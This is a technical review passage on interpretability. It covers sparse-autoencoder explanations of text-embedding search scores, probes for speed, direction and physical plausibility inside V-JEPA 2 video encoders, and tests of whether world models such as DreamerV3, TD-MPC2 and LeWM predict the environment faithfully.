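Much of the detail that inversion needs has little effect on search. Seputis and colleagues rounded the numbers in GTR-base's vectors to 8 bits. On NFCorpus, a collection of medical documents, the overlap between recovered and original texts fell from 63.1 to 20.7 on a scale of 0 to 100, while retrieval quality fell from 0.246 to 0.245 on a scale of 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they added a little noise. Some of the loss in overlap may have occurred because the inversion model was trained on exact vectors, but the search results barely depended on the detail it needed. Inversion therefore tests whether information is present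 in an embedding, but finding out whether search uses that information requires measuring its effect on similarity scores.

*Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) studies similarity scores directly by attributing them to pairs of tokens. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides larger units, which can capture the same idea expressed in different words.

### A dictionary that preserves rankings

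An SAE for text embeddings works like one for an image encoder such as DINOv2, except that each text has only one activation. Minimising reconstruction error alone is risky because small errors can change how documents rank. If two documents have similarities of 0.71 and 0.70 to a query, an error of 0.02 in either similarity can reverse their order.

Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, therefore add a second term to the loss. For each query $q$, they convert the scores $f(q,d)$ of a set of documents into probabilities and penalise any change in these after reconstruction:

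$$P(q,d) = \frac{e^{f(q,d)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{f(q,d')}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \sum_{q}\sum_{d} P(q,d)\,\log\frac{P(q,d)}{P(\hat q,\hat d)}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the usual squared error, and $\hat q$ and $\hat d$ are the reconstructed embeddings. They applied this to BGE, an open embedding model, and measured the *mean reciprocal rank*, the average over queries of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. It was 0.361 with the original embeddings and 0.346 with reconstructions from 128 active features. Comparing the feature activations directly gave 0.331, or 0.276 when the SAE was trained without the second term.

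To label a feature, Kang and colleagues collected the 512 documents that activated it most, extracted the word patterns responsible, and had GPT-4o-mini summarise them. The labels vary in quality. For a passage about divorce lawyers' fees, one of the most active features was labelled "cost, pricing, expenses, rates, income", but another was labelled "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions", which seems to mix two senses of *court*. A feature active for "best wr in nfl history" was labelled "wildcard, subsequences, activation, neuron", which apparently describes the labelling procedure.

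In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) tested feature labels on people. They trained an SAE on SimLM, another embedding model for search, and had a language model describe what each feature's top passages had in common. Annotators who were given the descriptions and strengths of a passage's active features picked that passage from ten candidates 94.3 percent of the time. Other annotators predicted which of two passages SimLM would rank higher for a query. They were right 92.1 percent of the time in a version of this task where SimLM had ranked an irrelevant passage above the relevant one, so judging by relevance would have given the wrong answer. But the features leave out part of what determines the ranking, since using the SAE's reconstructions lowered SimLM's mean reciprocal rank from 0.411 to 0.328.

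### A similarity score as a sum

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, provide an example with real numbers. Their SAE represents each medical text by at most 64 of 3,072 features, and their search system ranks texts by the cosine of these sparse codes. If $z^q$ and $z^d$ are the codes of a query and a document, scaled to length 1, their similarity is

$$s(q,d) = \sum_i z_i^q\, z_i^d ,$$

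so only features active in both texts contribute.

The query is "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?" Passage A reports that kidney stones make quality of life worse. Passage B is about a different disease and mentions patients who had been treated for kidney stones. Multiplying the activations gives each feature's contribution:

| Feature | Query | Passage A | Contribution to A | Passage B | Contribution to B |
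|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| quality of life | 0.581 | 0.514 | 0.299 | 0.317 | 0.184 |
| kidney stones | 0.502 | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.340 | 0.171 |
| kidney disease | 0.255 | 0.078 | 0.020 | 0.270 | 0.069 |
| pandemic impact | 0.226 | 0.139 | 0.031 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Sum | | | 0.594 | | 0.424 |

According to Bouchacourt and Brison, these four features account for 77 percent of A's score and 76 percent of B's, so the full scores are about 0.77 and 0.56. The label "pandemic impact" is probably too narrow, because the query doesn't mention a pandemic.

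If we remove *quality of life* from the query, A's score falls by 0.299 and B's by 0.184. The query's code now has a length of $\sqrt{1-0.581^2} \approx 0.81$, and dividing by this length gives new scores of about 0.58 for A and 0.46 for B. A still ranks first, but its lead shrinks by more than 40 percent, from 0.21 to 0.12.

The same calculation can help diagnose errors. Another query was about the laboratory monitoring newborns need while taking retinoid drugs. A passage about acne patients ranked 4th, while one containing the answer ranked 23rd. The acne passage scored higher on *laboratory*, *retinoids* and *surveillance*, which together outweighed *infant health*, a feature active only in the correct passage. These four features explain only 53 and 35 percent of the two scores.

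The labels are less reliable than the arithmetic. When a language model used them to predict whether a feature would be active in new texts, the correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 0.44 on the dataset used for training and 0.23 to 0.33 on five others. Five medical experts did much better, and their averaged answers were right in 27 of 30 cases. However, Bouchacourt and Brison had chosen the features for the expert test from the 60 with the best automatic scores.

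The sum is also exact only for the sparse codes, not for the original embeddings, because feature directions can overlap. If one text activates only *kidney stones*, another activates only *kidney disease*, and the two directions have a cosine of 0.6, the codes have a similarity of 0 while the decoded vectors have a similarity of 0.6, ignoring the decoder's constant offset. Bouchacourt and Brison also trained their SAE to match queries with documents that people had marked as relevant, which raised retrieval quality on the training dataset from 53.1 to 57.1 out of 100. The sum therefore explains their modified search system rather than the original embedding model.

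Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, tested whether the features affected the original similarity scores. They took the features shared by a query and a document and removed those directions from the document's original embedding. Similarity fell on all seven datasets. Removing features active only in the document raised similarity overall, so the drop was not just a result of damaging the vector.

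To get more specific labels, Cai and colleagues also used small networks that predict the embeddings of a summary and other texts that a language model would write about the document. For a query about Marx's account of profit, an ordinary SAE gave shared features such as "Detailed explanations of concepts", while theirs also gave "Surplus value and capitalist profit". That feature was active only in the predicted embeddings, not the document's own, so this more specific label may partly reflect what the language model contributed.

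### Editing what a search returns

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on text-embedding-3-small embeddings of scientific abstracts, then edited features to steer searches. In 100 search queries, they switched off one well-labelled feature and strengthened another. A language model then compared the top ten papers before and after the edit, and chose from five options which features had changed. When the edited query had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the original, the model's answers were about 20 percent more accurate than when another language model had rewritten the query in words.

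Kang and colleagues took queries with two possible emphases and strengthened a feature for each emphasis in turn. For "What is the primary focus of a university education?", strengthening a feature for employment raised the number of employment-related documents in the top five from two to three, and strengthening one for learning raised the number of learning-related documents from three to five. Across ten such edits on two embedding models, the number of related documents rose in nine cases and stayed at zero in one.

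They also reached a perfect mean reciprocal rank of 1.0 by strengthening features in the relevant documents. Bouchacourt and Brison object that this test is circular, since it uses the relevant documents both to choose what to edit and to measure the improvement. A search engine doesn't know in advance which documents are relevant.

Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features*. They identified features that changed when extra generated text improved a query's results, combined the features' directions, and added the same combination to the internal activations of every new query. They used separate queries to choose the strength and the layer. On a standard set of web searches, mean reciprocal rank rose from 33.4 to 33.9 out of 100 for SimLM and from 30.49 to 30.53 for a Qwen embedding model. The largest gain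 on any measure was 1.5 points. Editing can move results towards a chosen topic, but it improves relevance only slightly when the edit can't use the correct answers.

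## V-JEPA 2: looking for physical quantities in a video model

V-JEPA 2, a family of video encoders from Meta, learns from video without captions and outputs only vectors, so researchers can't try to recover the original words as they can with a text embedding. Because the model is trained to predict parts of a scene it has not seen, they have instead tried to read speed, direction, acceleration, and whether an event is physically possible from it.

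### Predicting vectors instead of pixels

V-JEPA 2 cuts a video into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels that each span two frames. During training, as Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) explain in *V-JEPA 2*, some blocks are missing from the input. The encoder $E_\theta$ processes the remaining video $x$, and a second network, the predictor $P_\phi$, estimates the vectors of the missing blocks. The loss is the sum of absolute errors,

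$$\mathcal{L} = \big\lVert P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\big) \big\rVert_1 ,$$

where $y$ is the complete video and $\Delta_y$ marks where the missing blocks were. The target vectors come from a copy of the encoder whose weights $\bar\theta$ are a slow-moving average of $\theta$, and sg means that training treats them as fixed. Without these two precautions, the networks could reduce the loss to zero by giving every block the same vector.

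A model trained this way can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the position of each blade of grass, and keep predictable ones, such as the path of a thrown ball. The largest encoder has about a billion parameters, and the training data include more than a million hours of video. A later version also takes a robot's proposed action as input. Whether its predictions follow the real dynamics is a separate question. No part of the model turns its vectors back into a picture. VideoMAE, the usual comparison model, reconstructs the pixels of the missing blocks, but its developers keep only the encoder after training, so the interpreter has only vectors to study there too.

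V-JEPA has one built-in readout, its prediction error. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) compares this error, called surprise, on pairs of videos that differ only in one impossible event. A higher error on the impossible video counts as a correct response. The measure needs no probe, but it is a single number that doesn't show which physical quantity produced it. It is also noisy. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), the frame-by-frame errors of V-JEPA models looked much the same for both videos of a pair.

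### A jump a third of the way through

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, looked inside the encoder instead. They used IntPhys, a set of computer-generated videos with matched possible and impossible versions of each scene. In the impossible version, an object vanishes or appears from nowhere, a cube turns into a cone, or a moving object suddenly reverses. The two versions differ only at a single breakpoint frame, so colour and texture don't distinguish them. At every layer, they averaged the activations of all blocks and trained a linear probe to tell possible videos from impossible ones.

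In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near 50 percent in the early layers, then jumped to about 85 to 95 percent roughly a third of the way through the network. Joseph and colleagues call this stretch the *Physics Emergence Zone*. The jump occurred at the same relative depth for all three kinds of violation. Accuracy peaked in the middle third and declined towards the output. As a check, they trained a new predictor on each layer's activations and measured surprise. The middle layers again worked best.

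The largest VideoMAE-v2 model showed a similar rise, but smaller ones did not show it reliably. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) found an almost flat curve in a 12-layer VideoMAE, which started at 69.8 percent at the first layer and peaked at 70.1 percent at the sixth. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reproduced the rise in V-JEPA 2 and also found that the physical signal in video diffusion models was strongest at intermediate depth.

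Whether probe accuracy declines towards the output depends on the test. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics*, probed V-JEPA 2 at four depths on MVP, a benchmark of similar-looking video pairs with opposite answers, where a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. A small nonlinear probe scored 51.6 percent a quarter of the way through the model and 86.3 percent at the last layer. The type of probe mattered just as much. The best linear probe reached 47.9 percent, while a probe with its own attention layers, which could compare moments in the video, reached 94.4 percent. This last probe scored only 8.8 percent when trained on random labels, so its capacity alone doesn't explain the result. But the information was clearly not in a form that a linear probe could read well.

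### Speed early, direction late

A model could use many different physical quantities to judge that a video is impossible. To separate these quantities, Joseph and colleagues simulated a ball rolling without friction under an overhead camera. One dataset has 392 videos, one for each combination of eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. Another has 280 videos in which the ball starts at rest and accelerates at one of five constant rates. Each video lasts two thirds of a second.

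Linear probes could decode speed and the magnitude of acceleration from the earliest layers, but could decode the direction of motion reliably only from about a third of the way through the model. The distinction between possible and impossible videos also appeared at that depth, and the velocity components $v_x$ and $v_y$, which depend on both speed and direction, became much easier to decode there.

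Speed may be available early partly because of the input format. Each block already spans two frames, so the amount of change within it gives a clue to speed before any layer compares distant parts of the video. *Does Physics Live in the Activations* (2026) found something similar in video diffusion models, whose compressed input merges several frames and already allows a partial readout of speed. For gravity, however, the compressed input explained only 7 to 12 percent of the variance, while the network's activations explained 41 to 81 percent. Reporting this input baseline is a simple way to show how much the network has added.

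V-JEPA 2's early layers also contain direction information, but it is fragmented. Before layer 8 of the 24-layer model, no single block's activation was enough to decode direction. From layer 8 on, many individual blocks were enough, and a probe trained on one half of the frame also worked on the other half.

Joseph and colleagues also conclude that the network doesn't derive acceleration from velocity, because both are readable at the same stage. Their data can't fully support this. If a ball starts at rest and accelerates steadily, its speed at any given moment is proportional to its acceleration, so a probe for acceleration could succeed by reading speed.

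### Control tasks and attention ablations

Joseph and colleagues ran the same probes on other tasks to test whether the jump a third of the way through the model was specific to physics. Counting objects, classifying photographs and recognising everyday actions showed no such jump, but detecting whether a video's frames had been shuffled did. The jump seems to concern order and coherence over time, of which physical plausibility is one case.

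At this depth, some attention heads begin to focus on blocks that are close in space and time, while others also attend to distant ones. Joseph and colleagues blocked attention to nearby positions only in these layers and repeated the probes. In the table, distances in space are in blocks and distances in time are in two-frame steps. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

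| Blocked attention | Direction ($R^2$) | Possible or impossible (%) | Photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Up to 3 blocks away | 0.95 | 67.2 | 33.3 |
| Up to 1 step away | 0.94 | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| Both of these | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |
| Up to 3 steps away | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Up to 13 blocks and 6 steps away | below 0 | 50.8 | 11.2 |

Blocking attention between nearby positions in space alone or in time alone barely affected the direction signal, but blocking both nearly eliminated it without affecting results on photographs. This is good evidence that local comparisons help build the signal. The last row shows that larger ablations are less selective. Repeating the smaller ones at other depths would test whether the effect is specific to these layers.

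### Direction as a circle

A researcher who trains a probe has to decide in advance which quantity to look for and how to represent it. Physics textbooks often express direction as an angle, but angles work poorly for a linear probe.

Suppose two numbers in an activation encode the direction of motion $\theta$ as a point on a circle, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. A ball moving right gives (1, 0), up (0, 1), left (−1, 0) and down (0, −1). The best linear probe for the angles 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° is

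$$\hat\theta = 135 - 90\cos\theta - 90\sin\theta .$$

The probe predicts 45° for both right and up, and 225° for both left and down. It is wrong by 45° every time, even though the activation contains the exact direction. Its $R^2$ is still 0.8, which many people would consider a success. A probe with two outputs, one for the cosine of the angle and one for the sine, makes no errors.

Joseph and colleagues used this two-part form, and the network turned out to suit it. They modelled the response of each unit in the MLP layers as

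$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_{\cos}\cos\theta + \beta_{\sin}\sin\theta ,$$

so a unit with $\beta_{\cos} = \beta_{\sin} = 1$ responds most at 45°. At layer 8, most units had a clear preferred direction, and together the preferences covered the full circle. Layer 0 had no such order, and neither did the units' responses to speed. Neuroscientists have found a similar arrangement in the visual cortex of primates.

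The circle is only part of how the model encodes direction. Joseph and colleagues trained a probe, removed the dimensions it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until the probes failed. For direction, they had to remove about 40 to 50 dimensions around the jump and up to 80 near the output. For the possible-impossible judgement, they had to remove about 20.

This redundancy makes direction hard to change. Imagine 20 copies of the pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and a probe that averages them. If the ball moves right and a researcher changes one copy to point up, the average becomes (0.95, 0.05), a turn of 3 degrees. Changing ten copies turns it by 45 degrees. Joseph and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried to steer every video's activations towards 90° and measured the result with a separate probe, trained on different videos. Before steering, this probe's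 reading was 82.9 degrees from the target on average. Altering one to five of the earlier probes' dimensions left the error above 50 degrees, while altering 20 probes, or 40 dimensions, reduced it to 11.9.

Alam steered VideoMAE by adding a probe's weights to the activations and then used the same probe to judge the effect, so a higher score was guaranteed. The experiment with a separate probe avoids this problem, but it only shows that one probe's output follows another's. Neither experiment measured changes in what the model predicts about the video.

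### Separate dimensions for motion and possibility

A physics simulator would compute an object's velocity once and reuse it, for instance to check whether the object's path is continuous. Joseph and colleagues looked for such reuse by comparing the dimensions that probes need for each task. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two sets of dimensions, the overlap is

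$$\frac{\lVert Q_A^\top Q_B \rVert_F^2}{\dim(B)} ,$$

the share of set $B$ that lies within set $A$. At layer 8, with a stricter rule for stopping, direction occupied 136 of the activation's 1,024 dimensions. A random set of that size would contain 136/1,024, or 13.3 percent, of any other set. The measured overlap with the possible-impossible dimensions was 12.9 percent, and the average angle was 69 degrees, which is also about what chance predicts. Speed overlapped by 3 percent or less, again no more than chance.

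Joseph and colleagues conclude from this that the model builds separate representations for separate tasks instead of reusing them. The measurements show that linear probes for the two tasks rely on different dimensions, but an MLP could still compute plausibility from direction and write the result into other dimensions. Removing the direction dimensions at layer 8 and probing for plausibility a few layers later would test that.

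### Motion or a series of positions

A more basic doubt is whether a probe for direction detects motion at all. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, point out that it could be reading positions instead. A probe can predict movement to the right from a ball's position on the left and then in the middle, even if nothing in the network represents movement. This could happen with the rolling-ball videos. The balls start within two metres of the centre and the fastest travel more than four, so a fast ball moving right always ends up on the right.

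Li and colleagues designed videos that remove the shortcut. A white ball moves across a grey background, and its starting positions, many of them off-screen, are spread so that in every frame it is equally likely to be anywhere on the screen. For each video they compute the covariance

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\psi_t - \bar\psi)(\tau_t - \bar\tau) ,$$

where $\psi_t$ is the strength of a feature at the ball's location in frame $t$, and $\tau_t$ is a motion quantity such as horizontal velocity. If the feature depends only on where the ball is, its expected value is the same number $\mu$ in every frame. The expected covariance is then $\frac{\mu}{T}\sum_t(\tau_t - \bar\tau)$, which is zero. An average clearly different from zero across 3,000 videos therefore means that the feature draws on more than the current position.

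V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE contain such features, but DINOv2, which processes each frame separately, has none. The test doesn't show which motion quantity a feature encodes. Li and colleagues found motion features with sparse autoencoders, but erasing them did not consistently affect action recognition more than erasing static features did.

### Turning activations into symbols

Some methods avoid naming a quantity. Sparse autoencoders are one option, although *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that standard ones don't represent a concept consistently from frame to frame. Liu (2026) used a coarser method in *Probing the Latent World*, replacing each of V-JEPA 2's activations with one of eight symbols. A small trained layer projects each activation to a vector of 256 numbers and scales that vector to length 1. The nearest of eight learned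 reference vectors then determines the symbol. The encoder stays frozen, and training uses no labels.

Liu applied this to 48 short clips of five activities and took the most common symbol in each clip. Symbol 5 was the most common for every activity. Nearly all archery clips received it, as did about 90 percent of bowling clips, and the other bowling clips received symbol 4. Marching clips varied more, with roughly 70 percent receiving symbol 5, 20 percent symbol 4 and 10 percent symbol 3. Liu reports that a symbol carries 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about which of two activities a clip shows. These figures match a calculation using natural logarithms, which doesn't give bits, and the symbol frequencies imply slightly more, about 0.05 to 0.17 bits. A symbol that perfectly distinguished the two activities would carry 1 bit.

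Liu interprets the dominant symbol as a sign that V-JEPA 2 represents different activities through shared physical structure, but it may dominate because eight symbols are too few. With nine or ten clips per activity, the difference between archery and bowling is about one clip. Liu acknowledges that the very small p-values are calculated as if the 1,568 blocks of a clip were independent observations. Archery and bowling also differ in background and lighting, so the symbols may reflect those differences rather than physics.

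The approach adds a record of symbols that anyone can count and compare without deciding beforehand what to look for. But like the features of a sparse autoencoder, the symbols come without labels, and so far they distinguish very little. *Discrete JEPA* (2025) builds symbols into the training of a new model, so its method doesn't help interpret an existing one.

### Teaching a language model to read speed

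The opposite approach attaches a language model to the encoder and asks it questions. The language model may answer from its own knowledge, which is a known risk, but it may also fail to use what the encoder represents. *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports a case of the second problem with V-JEPA 2.1, a successor of V-JEPA 2. The test asked whether one copy of a clip played faster than, slower than or at the same speed as another, on 540 items where chance is 33.3 percent. A linear probe on the frozen encoder was right 86.7 percent of the time, and a probe after the connector was right 83.5 percent of the time. The language model, trained on ordinary captions and questions, was right 33.7 percent of the time. Its answers failed to reveal information that the encoder represents, as did the logit lens on DINOv2's patches.

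Kim and colleagues attribute this to the training data, since most captions can be written and most questions answered without tracking how a scene changes. They added examples made by reversing, mirroring or re-timing existing clips. A clip and its altered copy show the same scene but need different answers to the same question, so the model can't choose between the answers by recognising the scene. These examples made up only about 6 percent of the training data, and accuracy on the speed items rose to 92.8 percent.

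A controlled comparison suggests that the encoder mattered, and that the language model didn't just learn the task from the new examples. After the same training, the model scored 98.7 percent on these items with V-JEPA but only 55.7 percent with SigLIP, an encoder that processes frames separately. When Kim and colleagues replaced each clip with repeated copies of its middle frame, their models dropped close to chance on a wider set of such questions.

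They also explain why V-JEPA is easier to learn from. Let $d$ be half the difference between the activations for a clip and for its altered copy, and let $y$ be 1 or −1 depending on which way the change goes. The consistency of the change across videos is

$$\kappa = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[y\,d] \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert d \rVert^2} ,$$

which is 1 if every video's activations shift by the same vector. It was 20 to 100 times higher for V-JEPA than for SigLIP. VideoMAE had consistent shifts for speed and mirroring but not for playing a clip backwards.

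Unlike a probe, V-JEPA-LM answers in words, and it generalizes to speeds that were not in its training examples. Researchers still have to choose the quantities in advance, because they decide which changes to teach. V-JEPA-LM also makes it possible to test whether the language model uses the speed information, a kind of test the probing studies lack. Kim and colleagues removed eight speed dimensions from the language model's visual input, and accuracy on new combinations of speeds fell from 98.9 to 65.7 percent. When they instead removed random dimensions that carried as much of the signal, accuracy was 97.2 percent. The language model therefore relies on the speed dimensions. Testing whether V-JEPA's own predictor also relies on them would require removing them between the encoder and the predictor, then measuring how well the predictor still fills in the missing blocks.

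## World models for control: does the internal simulation follow the real one?

V-JEPA 2 learns physics mostly by watching video, but a world model for control also has to predict the results of an agent's own actions. Probes on a passive video model can't show whether such predictions are right, because a latent state may describe the present correctly while the predictions made from it diverge from what happens.

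An encoder $h$ computes the latent state $z$ from the observations $x$ and actions $a$ so far, and a dynamics model $\hat f$ predicts the next one:

$$z_t = h(x_{\le t}, a_{<t}), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \hat f(z_t, a_t)$$

A chain of such predictions, each made from the last, is a *rollout*.

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 differ in what their training requires the latent state to contain. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, which learns to reconstruct the image from the latent state and to predict the *reward*, the environment's numerical score for the agent. According to *TD-MPC2* (2023), TD-MPC2 learns to predict the next latent state, the reward and the total of future rewards, without reconstructing observations.

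LeWM uses neither images nor reward as targets. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train it on recorded images and actions with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z) ,$$

where the second term pushes the latent states $Z$ towards a Gaussian distribution. Like the precautions in V-JEPA 2's training, this stops the encoder from giving every image the same vector. To act, LeWM encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted final state lies close to it.

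| Model | Reconstructs images | Learns from reward | Chooses actions by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | yes | yes | a policy trained on latent rollouts |
| TD-MPC2 | no | yes | searching over action sequences |
| LeWM | no | no | searching for a path to a goal image |

### Game states inside IRIS and DIAMOND

Two world models of Atari games provide encouraging evidence. IRIS converts each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates the next frame with a diffusion model. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) trained probes on 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong, using labels from the console's memory.

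In Breakout, the best linear probes predicted the ball's horizontal position with an $R^2$ of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, and its vertical position with 0.58 and 0.57. Linear probes on raw pixels did worse than guessing the average, so the models' internal representations made the ball's position easier to extract. The probes also predicted the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly, but so did probes on raw pixels. In Pong, the $R^2$ for the ball's position was higher, at 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

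These numbers mainly reflect how the models encode single frames. In IRIS, the tokenizer alone gave 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, and the transformer that makes the predictions added only 0.02.

Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the probes' directions. The stronger the push, the more the predicted tokens changed, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses the information, but the evidence is weak because pushing harder in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more. A stronger test would check whether a push towards "ball further left" makes the model predict a ball further left.

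### Two conditions for a faithful model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define what a correct internal simulation would be. Let $s$ be the true state of the environment, $f$ the true dynamics and $r$ the combined map from a state, through the observation, to the latent state. A *faithful* model meets two conditions. Encoding and prediction must commute, meaning that letting the world move and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then predicting:

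$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s,a)) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

The encoder must also lose no information about the state, so no two states may share a latent state.

A model of a sliding puck can meet the second condition and fail the first. Suppose its latent state holds the puck's position and velocity exactly, but its learned dynamics omit friction. The puck starts with a velocity of 1, and friction reduces the true velocity by 10 percent each step. After ten steps, the true velocity is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, but the model still predicts 1. The puck has travelled about 6.5 units, but the model predicts 10. A probe on the encoded state still scores perfectly at every step, because the encoder computes that state from each new frame without using the faulty dynamics.

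To detect such errors, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider propose *latent rollout consistency*, or LRC. For each test episode $e$, the model predicts $H$ steps ahead from the start, using the recorded actions but no further observations. The measure compares the prediction $\hat z_{e,H}$ with the latent state $z_{e,H}$ that the encoder computes from what really happened:

$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \hat z_{e,H} \rVert^2}{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \bar z_H \rVert^2}$$

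Here $\bar z_H$ is the average of $z_{e,H}$ over the episodes. The score is on the same scale as $R^2$, and a faithful model scores 1 (or 100 percent) at every horizon. If the pucks' starting velocities average zero, the score for the velocity coordinate is 0.99 after one step and about −2.5 after ten, so a one-step test would barely detect the missing friction. A high LRC doesn't by itself show that a model is faithful, because an encoder can make its latent states easy to predict by discarding whatever is hard to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also train probes to predict the true state.

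### High reward with poor prediction

The researchers tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simple simulated tasks, each with a state described by three to six numbers. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright and balances it. In CartPole, it does this by moving a cart, and in Reacher, it moves the fingertip of a two-link arm to a target. The researchers trained one version of each model on images and another on the true state, with four random starts. They then measured LRC on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task.

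The table gives LRC in CartPole after ten steps, in percent. For the last column, the true velocities were supplied along with the images during encoding, but not during the rollout.

| Model | True state | Images | Images and velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2 | 63.8 | 37.9 |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4 | 29.6 | 80.8 |
| LeWM | 100.0 | 96.7 | 99.6 |

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could solve the tasks from images despite very low LRC. The contrast is strongest for a TD-MPC2 variant that received a single frame plus the velocities. It earned a reward of 865, nearly matching the 878 earned by the version that received the true state, but its LRC fell from 79.5 percent after ten steps to 5.0 percent after thirty.

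LeWM showed the opposite pattern, predicting well from images for ten steps but scoring only 151, compared with 757 from the true state. Swinging the pole up takes more than 30 steps, and LeWM has no policy or value estimate trained on reward to make up for errors in a long rollout.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider state in their abstract that none of the models solves the task by faithfully modelling the environment. This fits the versions trained on images. But LeWM, given the true state as input, solved CartPole with an LRC of 99.9 percent after thirty steps, which comes close to a counterexample.

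The test data may also exaggerate the failures. The test used episodes from a random policy, which also produced half of LeWM's training episodes, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from episodes that their own controllers produced. Unfamiliar situations can't fully explain the failures, though, because TD-MPC2 reached 97.4 percent on the same kind of test when it received the true state.

The probes help locate the problem. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider express each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels. For positions, the error was 0 to 7 percent in most conditions and differed little between image and true-state inputs. For velocities, it was 3 to 22 percent, and much larger for models trained on images. A single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it moves, so the model has to infer velocity from several frames. Supplying the velocities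 raised LRC for TD-MPC2 and LeWM but not for DreamerV3, and it barely changed the rewards.

Images also present the state in a complicated form. One experiment isolated this effect by passing CartPole's five state numbers through an invertible scrambling network, which loses no information. LeWM still solved the task after one layer of scrambling but failed after two, even though the probe's position error had risen only from about 0.5 to just over 1.5 percent. A probe result can therefore look excellent even when the errors are large enough to make planning fail.

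They also planned with CartPole's real simulator and added noise. When the noise affected the dynamics, reward fell along with LRC, while a nonlinear probe still recovered the state perfectly. When it affected the encoder, LRC collapsed but reward could stay high. A low LRC therefore means that a rollout predicts the future poorly, but the agent may still act well.

### Decoded images as explanations

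When a model can turn its predictions into pictures, a person can watch the future it predicts. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) froze DreamerV3, DIAMOND and three other models and let an independently trained policy play inside each one. In the resulting pictures, balls vanished or reversed direction in mid-flight, and a paddle disappeared. The pictures looked consistent when the agents' own policies played inside the same models, so someone who watched only those simulations would have missed the faults.

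The faults also affect control. Lu and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside the frozen models, then tested them in real Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21. With DIAMOND, the original agent scored 19.7 and the new policy −9.6. With DreamerV3, the score fell from −5.5 to −20.9. Each of these results comes from a single training run, but Lu and colleagues also tested four models on 26 Atari games, and the new policy did worse than the original agent in 22 to 26 of the games, depending on the model. DIAMOND's failure in Pong is notable because Zhang's probes recovered the ball's position almost perfectly, though from a separately trained copy of the model.

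One explanation is that the original agents keep updating the world model with new experience, so it only has to be accurate near their current behaviour. Lu and colleagues tested this by freezing the world models at different stages while the policy kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, but Simulus, another of the five, did not, so the explanation is at best partial.

A decoded image can also leave out something the latent state contains. The usual image loss covers every pixel, and a four-pixel ball makes up only 0.1 percent of a 64-by-64 frame, so omitting it barely raises the loss. Lu and colleagues added a loss for the ball's pixels alone. Policies trained on the generated images then scored 6 to 12 points higher in four of the five models, though still far below 21.

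DreamerV3's policy acts on the latent state, not the decoded picture, so a ball missing from the picture could reflect an error in either the decoder or the dynamics model. Decoding the latent state of the matching real frame would help to distinguish the two. If the ball appears there but not in the decoded prediction, the decoder can draw it and the dynamics model has probably lost it. The new DreamerV3 policy was trained on latent states, so decoder errors can't explain its poor score.

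### Whether forecasts depend on what a probe reads

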